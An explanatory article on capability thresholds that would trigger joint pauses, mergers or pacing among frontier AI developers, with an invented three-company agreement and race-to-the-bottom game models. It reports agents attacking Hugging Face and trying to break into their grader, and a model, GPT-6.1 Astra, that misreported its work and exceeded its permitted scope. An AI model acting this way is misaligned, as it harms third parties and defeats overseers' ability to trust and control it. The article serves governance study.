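# Capability thresholds as triggers for coordination between AGI developers

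## What a coordination point is

In AI governance, a coordination point is a level of measured capability at which several competing developers have agreed, or are expected, to change their conduct together. Below that level they compete as usual. Once a test shows that a model has reached it, they merge their efforts, stop certain work at the same time, or slow down. Coordination points address the problem that a company that thinks everyone is going too fast still has reason not to slow down alone, because its rivals will pass it.

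The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are mentioned most often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

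Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, so two companies that promise to act "when AGI arrives" may act years apart if one counts only a system that could replace a whole research department and the other counts one that could replace a good office worker.

Most of these proposals address the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a small-scale example from 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage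 was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage.

His argument separates what a model tends to do from what it can do. A capability evaluation tests the second. For example, an evaluator might give a model two hundred programming jobs, each of which takes a skilled person a known number of hours, and count how many it finishes. Developers need such tests because a model's abilities come from training on a great deal of data, and developers only find out afterward what those abilities are. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for joint stops, starts from the fact that training can produce abilities nobody intended or predicted, some of them dangerous. A capability threshold is a stated score on a capability evaluation that triggers a prescribed action. A high score indicates roughly how much harm would follow if the model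 were misaligned, but not whether it is.

### An invented agreement in five parts

A working coordination point needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, an adjudicator, a joint response and an exit condition. Suppose three fictional frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign the following agreement, in which all the numbers are made up.

1. The quantity measured is each model's time horizon on AI research tasks: the length of task, in a skilled engineer's working hours, that the model completes half the time.
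2. The threshold is 160 hours, about a month of one person's work.
3. The adjudicator is a testing institute that none of the three controls. It tests every new model, released or not, within two weeks of the end of training.
4. The joint response is a stop. Within seven days of the institute's finding that any of their models has reached 160 hours, all three cease training more capable ones. They may go on selling the models they have, and go on with safety research.
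5. The exit condition is a test of oversight. The institute hides 100 acts of sabotage in AI-written code at each company. Training resumes, for all three on the same day, once each company's monitoring has caught at least 95.

The three chose research tasks because they fear automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Capabilities might then improve faster than anyone can check them. Developers worried about biological weapons would instead test knowledge of pathogens. Whatever the test, the three companies' scores are comparable only if the test conditions match. They would not match if Birch's model got ten attempts at each task and Alder's got one.

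The threshold turns a continuous measure into a yes-or-no decision, so Alder, Birch and Cedar stop their most valuable work at 165 hours but not at 155. But the test only produces an estimate, and a best guess of 155 hours might have a plausible range of 90 to 270. The agreement therefore has to state which figure counts. The three companies choose the best guess, which is simple but means they will sometimes stop too late.

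The agreement has an adjudicator because the company whose model crosses the threshold has the most to lose from admitting it. If Cedar ran its own tests, it could say that the tasks were unrepresentative or the scoring too generous, and might even believe it. The trigger, the event that puts the response into effect, is the institute's written finding rather than the score itself, so no company has to respond until the institute has ruled.

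The fourth clause goes beyond ordinary caution because it binds Alder and Birch even though their own models are still below the threshold. Without it, Cedar would have expected to lose its lead to one of them when it stopped, and wouldn't have signed.

Exit conditions get less attention than triggers, though a company deciding whether to sign would probably read the exit clause first. If a stop has no stated end, each party expects some other party to break it. The clause above is also flawed because all three parties must pass before any may resume. If Alder has the weakest product and is in no hurry, it can keep the others waiting just by failing.

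Suppose that in January the institute measures Birch's new model at 120 hours, which is below the threshold, so nobody has to stop training. In May it measures an unreleased Cedar model at 170 hours. A week later all three developers stop training, including Alder, whose best model is at 60 hours. By September Alder and Cedar have caught the required 95 acts of sabotage, but Birch has caught only 88. Birch rebuilds its monitoring and passes the test in November, and all three resume training. The same threshold can't trigger another stop, because Cedar already has a model above it. If the three want to stop again later, they need a higher threshold, perhaps 500 hours, and very likely a harder exit test. An agreement meant to last would set out a series of thresholds from the beginning.

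Alder, Birch and Cedar chose a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop specified work at the same time and under the same conditions. A different fourth clause could specify either of the other two kinds of joint response, consolidation or pacing. In consolidation, developers combine their work through a merger, a joint project or one developer assisting another. For example, Alder and Birch might send their researchers to Cedar. In pacing, developers deliberately limit how fast frontier capability rises without stopping it. For example, all three might wait sixty days before using a new model to help build the next.

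### Neighbouring ideas

A safety policy that a company sets for itself is not a coordination point, though it can look much like one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced an experimental rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts. The waiting rule has a capability trigger of a sort, a response, and an exit when the 14 days end. But Anthropic wrote the rule and decides when it applies, and no other company does anything differently as a result. OpenAI had met the limits of acting alone in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's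 leaders complain of making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and of the "real competitive cost".

A general moratorium has many parties and no capability trigger. It begins when the parties agree to it, regardless of what models can do at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about AI catastrophe, wants governments to halt all AI research that involves smarter-than-human systems. Its proposal uses a capability level, "smarter-than-human", to define which research the ban would cover, not when the ban would start.

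People who reject a moratorium may well accept a threshold. Amodei (2026), for example, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he wants regulators to have the power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to the list of his proposals in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. One reason to hold both views comes from his September essay, where he argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have added time nobody could use, because that year's models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on how capable models are when it starts, and a moratorium that starts on signature isn't tied to any capability level.

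A fixed date is the easiest commitment to check, because anyone can tell when it has passed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices that six American companies signed in September 2026. By early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Fixed dates work well for tasks like these but badly for limits on capability. A date chosen in advance relies on a forecast of progress, and if models improve faster than forecast, the limit takes effect after they have passed the dangerous level.

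### Focal points

The definition at the start included levels at which developers "are expected" to act together, as well as levels they have agreed on. The looser wording allows for focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is an option people converge on because each expects the others to. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city, with no working phones, may both walk to the main railway station because each thinks the other will go there, even if it isn't the best place to wait.

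The essay *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* gives a reason to doubt that a capability threshold could serve as a coordination point without a contract. It argues that conditional policies make poor focal points because they change as people repeat them. "Shut it all down" is a good focal point because someone who hears a garbled version can work out the original. "Shut it all down if we see evidence of deception and power-seeking" has "free variables", such as how much evidence is needed and of what kind, which people can fill in to suit themselves when they pass it on. Any numerical limit has the same problem until everyone already has the same number in mind. The essay prefers "Only One Org", a form of consolidation in which only one organisation may do AGI research, so there is no number to argue over.

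This is a good objection to thresholds used as slogans, but a much weaker one to thresholds written into contracts. Alder, Birch and Cedar wrote down 160 hours, so the number doesn't need to be obvious to anyone else. Focal points still matter in two situations, though. The first is bargaining over the threshold. Cedar, whose model is already near the line, would like 400 hours, and Alder, far behind, would be happy with 100. They may settle on 160 partly because it is a month of one person's work, and the scale has no other landmarks. The second is when the developers can't sign anything, either because competition law prevents it or because one of them is in a country whose companies aren't part of the negotiations. They can then coordinate only on a level that each already expects the others to treat as special.

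AGI would probably fail as a coordination point when it was needed, because developers don't share an understanding of what level of capability the word refers to, and each would use its own definition. It looks like the natural candidate because everyone in the field knows the word and many people feel that something ought to change when AGI arrives.

Developers can try to turn a measure into a coordination point. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' scores over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says it wants to help establish a shared measure of progress. It is doubtful that this can be done deliberately. One reader replied to *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* that an idea usually spreads first, and people then start coordinating around it without much reflection.

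### From the 2018 charter to December 2026

The best-known early version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This trigger is a forecast, whereas the invented agreement uses a test score, and the charter doesn't specify who would make the forecast. OpenAI later restated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Also in 2018, people from OpenAI and DeepMind joined a workshop on AGI coordination. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, treats avoiding a race that cuts corners on safety as a primary concern.

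*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) introduced measured triggers. Developers would stop related work whenever anyone's model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests, and resume once they had met certain safety thresholds. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Of the proposals that followed on 30 November, Amodei's would work through legislation, while OpenAI's comes closer to a coordination point between companies. OpenAI's proposal would set shared standards at successive capability thresholds, with perplexity as a main measure. Moving beyond the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Of the five parts of a coordination point, the proposal has a quantity and a partial exit condition, but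 it gives no number for the threshold and names no adjudicator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

As of 3 December 2026, no frontier developers are publicly known to have made a binding agreement with one another to merge, pause or slow down at a measured level of capability. The accord is voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held talks in September, but these concerned cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss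 AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

The closest thing to a contract is a legally binding deal that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating the same month. It would let each company test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that they had not completed it. The deal contains no threshold and no promise to slow down, but it resembles the first step Duettmann and colleagues recommended, which was to cooperate early on concrete, lower-stakes matters so that precedents and mechanisms would already exist when the stakes rose.

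## Why joint action at a threshold might lower the risk of catastrophe

People who favour coordination points mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. A misaligned AI system can do more harm the more capable it is, and current training can leave serious misalignment in a model.
2. Researchers need time to find and correct misalignment, and they need to work on models near the frontier.
3. Competition shortens the time that developers spend at each level of capability.
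4. A developer that slows down alone loses its place and protects nobody, because its rivals carry on.
5. So if the leading developers all change course at a capability level they agreed on beforehand, they gain time when it is worth most, and none of them has to go first.

The argument is probably weakest at the word "serious" and at the assumption that researchers would make good use of the time.

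### Whether current training leaves serious misalignment

Few people dispute that more capable models can do more harm. A model that can't write working code can't break into a power company's network, whatever its goals. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may be wrong about the timing, but it is hard to dispute that the potential damage is growing.

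The dispute is over how misaligned today's models are. OpenAI supplied some evidence on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) gives the reasons in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it was permitted to do without checking back. It also sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

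Earlier models often stopped before finishing a job, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra also improved on this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Perhaps the training that taught the model to push through obstacles also taught it to push through limits. If so, the same training produced both the misalignment and a capability that OpenAI wanted. This is only a guess, since OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

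This case supports the argument because a leading developer set out to make a better model and got one that was more capable but less trustworthy. However, OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, and the company acted on it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model had long-term aims of its own, and they give the direction of the change but not its size. The case is therefore good evidence that training can leave a model misaligned, but much weaker evidence that the misalignment could lead to catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of that danger, because those agents attacked a real company. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

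The Astra decision doesn't show that tests would catch a worse problem. A test can catch a model misreporting its work if the model deceives badly, but a more capable model might deceive well enough to pass.

### Time at each level of capability

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why speed matters with a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, ordinary AI research advances a capability frontier, while safety research extends a safety range, the span of capability that developers know how to handle safely. Trouble starts when the frontier moves beyond the range. Racing moves the frontier faster, so researchers get less time with the systems at each level before the next arrives. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

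Suppose researchers need nine months to develop a reliable test for some kind of sabotage, and can only develop it on a model able to commit that sabotage. They finish in time if a new generation of models arrives every twelve months. If one arrives every six months, they are still working on the old generation when the new one is in use, and the new one may fail in a different way. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much of safety research consists of evaluating models for risk, so rushing development damages the work meant to make it safe.

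Racing gives safety researchers capable models sooner, but it also shortens the time they have with strong models that are not yet dangerous. Researchers need capable models to study, and these models can also do some of the safety research themselves, in which case a month with a strong model may be worth a year with a weak one. This is a reason to avoid low thresholds, but it gives little support to racing. If strong models are so valuable to safety research, researchers should want as much time as possible with them before models become dangerous.

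Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are already in that stretch. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that estimate, but his belief is at least consistent with what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave OpenAI a concrete failure to investigate.

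### Why a developer does not slow down alone

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, describe developers as facing a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off if they all cooperated but each believes it does better by not cooperating. They imagine several companies working on similar systems, with first place worth more than second and second worth more than third. If one company spends less on safety testing and moves faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut their testing too. The companies end up in about the same places as before, but with more dangerous systems. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing, even to the winner.

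Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't generally behave like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for their own safety failures. AI developers pay for less of the harm they might do, partly because much of it would fall on people who never bought the product, and partly because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

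Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable, and they admit that it may not be. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If second place is nearly as good as first, a company loses little by slowing down alone, and nobody needs an agreement. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it to examine a bad case.

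A developer can sometimes gain by slowing down alone. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for restraint. But it gave up only the release, and planned to keep the underlying system and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Customers give a company much less reason to stop building a more capable model that it hasn't yet offered to anyone.

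Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if the others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. A threshold agreement mainly reduces what a company stands to lose by stopping first, since everyone stops in the same week. It probably makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that secretly kept training while its rivals paused would pull ahead faster than in an open race. The shared losses should grow with capability, which is a reason to expect more cooperation at a high threshold than at a low one.

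### The race model of 2013

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of the race to the bottom. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

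A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with probability *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The second team does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *s* = Δ/*e* before the second team has an incentive to cut its own safety and overtake. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely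 safe.

For example, with enmity *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is the same, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by an average of 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At *e* = 1 the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five. With more teams, the best team tends to have a smaller lead and take fewer precautions, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

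These figures are not forecasts. They assume that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest, which seems like a lot. If capability matters twice as much (µ = 2), the risk with two teams falls from 67% to 42%. The model is useful for its mechanism, in which the leader would prefer to be safe and takes risks only because another team is close behind. In this model, an agreement that removed the threat of being overtaken would lower the risk even if researchers learned nothing during the delay. The five-step argument leaves out this benefit because it counts only the benefit of extra time.

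### Whether to publish the scores

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. This seems to weaken the case for coordination points, which depend on someone measuring capabilities and sharing the results. Their formulas give the following average risks of disaster.

| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
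|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it isn't available, because frontier developers know roughly how good their own models are and rivals can test the models they sell. The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns. Publishing makes no difference in the first two rows, raises the risk in the third and lowers it in the fourth, where the teams dislike each other less. This is because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a team that knows every team's capability takes risks when a rival is close.

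The level of enmity between developers can also change. The lawyer Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that working together on safety would make developers less hostile to each other and give each a stake in the others' precautions. If that happened, a scheme for sharing scores would help create the conditions in which sharing does the least harm.

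The 2013 result from Armstrong and colleagues applies to teams with no agreement. Each team learns how close the others are and can respond only by cutting precautions. Under a coordination point, a rival getting close to the agreed level means that everyone is about to stop. The paper itself mentions agreements as a way out of the race to the bottom. If the agreement collapses, the information becomes dangerous again, because every developer would know exactly how close its rivals were and have no promise from them to stop.

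The adjudicator could reduce this danger by keeping the scores confidential and announcing only that somebody has crossed the threshold. In the invented agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar, Birch would learn in May that a model had passed 160 hours. It wouldn't learn that the model was Cedar's, that it had scored 170, or that Alder was far behind at 60, though it could guess some of this.

### A newer model, in which firms can respond

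The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can react by changing speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety level, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above that level, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or increases as that firm goes further above the level. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Under pacing, the two firms' capabilities rise together, exactly level with safety.

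Whether firms will pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety level the same value it actually has. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- Below 0.5, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing whatever the other does.
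- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. A firm that expects its rival to race will race, and a firm that expects its rival to pace will pace.
- Above 1, pacing is still stable and racing regardless is not. Even against a rival that never slows, the leader gains from a spell of pacing.

In the worked case for the middle range, the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. The difference is only about 1.5%, and both firms would prefer to pace together from a tie, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

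A coordination point would be most useful in this middle range, where it would only have to give each firm a good reason to expect the other to slow down, without forcing either to act against its interests. A published threshold with a stopping date might be enough. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would need an outside authority to hold them to the agreement. Nobody knows which range real developers are in.

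Fudenberg and Koh's result on information is the opposite of the 2013 one. If each firm's newest models stay secret for a fixed time before it deploys them, a firm that cheats can race until its rival finds out. In the middle range, as long as the risk of disaster never climbs too high, pacing therefore lasts only if the secret period is short enough. With *g* at a half, a firm that raced in secret for six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. The rival could race in response, but it would never close the gap. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models.

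This result is the more relevant of the two for a threshold agreement, because developers who promise to stop need to know whether the others have stopped. It is also compatible with keeping scores confidential, since rivals only need to be told that a breach has happened, even though an evaluator needs to see everything.

The model makes some convenient assumptions. It has only two firms, and safety improves at the same speed whatever they do, even while both are pausing and there is no new AI model to study. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

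In the model, pausing after capabilities have passed the safety level keeps the danger from growing, but the existing AI systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting would take too long. A threshold set too high would therefore leave more risk in place and be harder to keep.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related conclusion about states. They adapt the 2013 model, in which a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so that the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of winning, as the harm from human extinction presumably would. In their version, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe (a figure based on surveys of AI researchers), or pause and accept no such risk. Racing is the only stable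 outcome when the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough. When they fear it more, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and when they fear it more still, both pause regardless.

Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The states it models respond to the danger they perceive, so a government that thinks the danger is invented will race however great the real danger is. The same is presumably true of companies. In the preprint's model, racing is also most likely when the competitors are nearly level, which is worrying because the leading American developers are only months apart.

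### Waiting for a capability level

None of these models contains an agreed test score that triggers a joint stop. Fudenberg and Koh come closest. In their pacing equilibrium, two tied firms race while they are below the safety level, and once they reach it they slow to the speed at which it rises. But both firms know that level exactly, whereas real developers would have to estimate it from imperfect tests. The models show why developers might need to move together, but not why they should wait for a test score when they could move today.

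One reason to wait is that developers will more readily promise to pause at a threshold than pause now. Suppose Alder's chief executive expects dangerous models in two years and Birch's expects them in twenty. They won't agree to pause this year, but they might both promise to stop at 160 hours, because Birch's chief executive doesn't expect the promise to restrict Birch for a long time. Developers who sign early also don't know which of them will be ahead when models reach the threshold, so each has less reason to bargain for terms that favour the leader or the laggard.

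The other reason is that developers will probably tolerate only a limited delay, and a capability trigger reserves that delay for the models that researchers most need to study. A pause set by date could do the same only if someone had forecast progress correctly.

But the leader has to keep its promise to stop when it has the most to gain from continuing, because it has just built its most valuable model. A threshold may also start a race. In the invented agreement, Cedar kept its large lead over Alder for months while all three companies kept selling their existing models. A company that expected this would want to be as far ahead as possible on the day of the stop, and might rush to build that lead. An agreement could reduce this effect by also limiting sales of the leading model, though the leader would be less likely to sign it.

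Acting now avoids all of this and doesn't depend on a test that might miss the dangerous model. Waiting for a higher threshold makes little sense to someone who thinks, like Amodei, that current models are already the right ones to study. A trigger appeals mainly to people who are unsure when the danger will come, or who have to reach agreement with people who think it is far away.

### Whether the delay would be worth having

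The developers might gain a year and waste it, because a pause on training doesn't make anyone do safety research, and a company could set its idle engineers to work on products. Amodei accepts this objection for the models of 2023. It is weaker now that there are specific failures to work on, such as the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra. An exit condition can also help. Birch had to rebuild its monitoring before anyone could resume, so wasted time would have cost all three companies in that agreement money. But an exit condition can't guarantee discoveries. Researchers may learn most of what they can from a model in its first few months, and after that a pause keeps them from the next model they need.

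A second worry is that chip factories keep running during a pause. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year, and the developer would normally train a model of size 1 this year, size 2 next year and size 4 the year after. If it pauses after the first model and resumes two years later, it can go straight to size 4, on the same date as it would have without the pause. On these assumptions the pause makes things worse, because researchers get two years with the small model instead of one but no time with the middle one, which would have taught them most about the large one.

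The assumptions are a bit unfair, since capability doesn't depend only on hardware. Developers learn from each model how to build the next, and if AI systems come to do much of the research, a pause would also slow improvement in the systems doing it. A long pause might also reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. But developers would still have more computing power at the end of the pause than at the beginning, so a well-designed agreement would limit the restart rather than end all at once. If developers had to resume at size 2 and stay there for a year, researchers would get the time with the middle model that they would have lost in a jump.

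Developers may also use up their willingness to slow down. If they stop in 2027 over a model that turns out to be harmless, investors, staff and governments will be less patient in 2029, when a model may be dangerous. Members can likewise use their lead over rivals outside the agreement only once. Both problems count against thresholds that are low or are triggered by mistake. But willingness might grow with practice, as Duettmann and colleagues hoped, because a short stop that ended on time would show nervous companies that stops do end. There is no evidence to settle this, because no group of frontier developers is publicly known to have tried a joint pause.

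The deepest disagreement is about how long alignment research will take. Delaying dangerous models by a year prevents a catastrophe only if researchers find a good enough solution during that extra year. The delay is unnecessary if they would have found one sooner anyway, and too short if they need another thirty years.

If the solution is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years after dangerous models become possible, there is a 10% chance that it comes during a one-year delay. If there is also a 20% chance that misaligned AGI would cause a catastrophe without the solution, the delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is a huge reduction for something that could kill everyone. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the reduction is a hundredth of a percentage point. That person might reasonably care more about the benefits lost by waiting, particularly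 if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. For someone who thinks the solution is equally likely to come at any time over fifty years, the chance that it comes during a one-year delay is 2%. People who think alignment is that hard tend to want a halt with no fixed end, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does, and to regard a pause of a few months as almost irrelevant.

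## What could be measured

Developers can stop together at a level of capability only if they can measure it. The measure needs to rise with the danger of losing control of AI systems, mean the same thing at rival companies, and be something outsiders can check. No existing measure does all three well.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a Washington roundtable whose participants wanted thresholds based on what AI systems can do in practice, such as automate research or work alone for long periods. They had little faith in academic benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They worried that a system pursuing an aim for a long time with little supervision could fail through a sustained pattern of behaviour that people struggle to notice or interrupt, and benchmark scores provide very little information about that risk.

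### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, a model attempts something harmful in a setting where it should do no real damage. To test autonomous cyber operations, for example, evaluators might build a copy of a company's network, give the model an ordinary employee's account, and see how far it gets towards controlling the main server. If a full attack takes 20 steps, they can record how many steps the model completes on average, or how often it completes all 20.

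Cyber tests probably have the clearest connection to loss of control. An AI system that escaped its developer's supervision would need other computers to run on, and building the botnet that Amodei fears would take the skills these tests measure. Knowledge of pathogens matters more for misuse by people, so developers worried mainly about misalignment would learn less from testing for it.

Current models are already strong at parts of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the world's most important software within a few weeks. This count comes from defensive work rather than a test, and a model that finds flaws can't necessarily combine them into an attack. But "can find serious flaws in important software" is no longer a useful threshold, because models have already passed it. Stanford HAI (2026), a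 university institute that publishes an annual survey of AI, also finds that models reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years. Once every model scores near 100%, a test can't distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it.

A test on a simulated network can overstate or understate an agent's ability to attack real ones. The attack is too easy if nobody is defending the network, and it may be too hard if there are no careless employees to trick. Agents can also attack the test itself, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face did when it tried to break into the system grading it.

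### Time horizons

The time horizon is less specific to one kind of harm. METR has skilled people carry out a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. A simple curve of this kind is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* at 12 hours and *k* at 1, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours are a person's working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

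Longer time horizons matter for loss of control because people have fewer natural occasions to check on a model that can finish a month's work alone. Such a model could also carry out a longer plan of its own if it had one. However, setting up a computer network and calming an angry customer might each take a person a day, and a model's horizon on the network task may be a poor guide to its horizon on the customer task. METR needs tasks it can score, which favours tasks like setting up a network.

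In the results Anthropic lists, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks.

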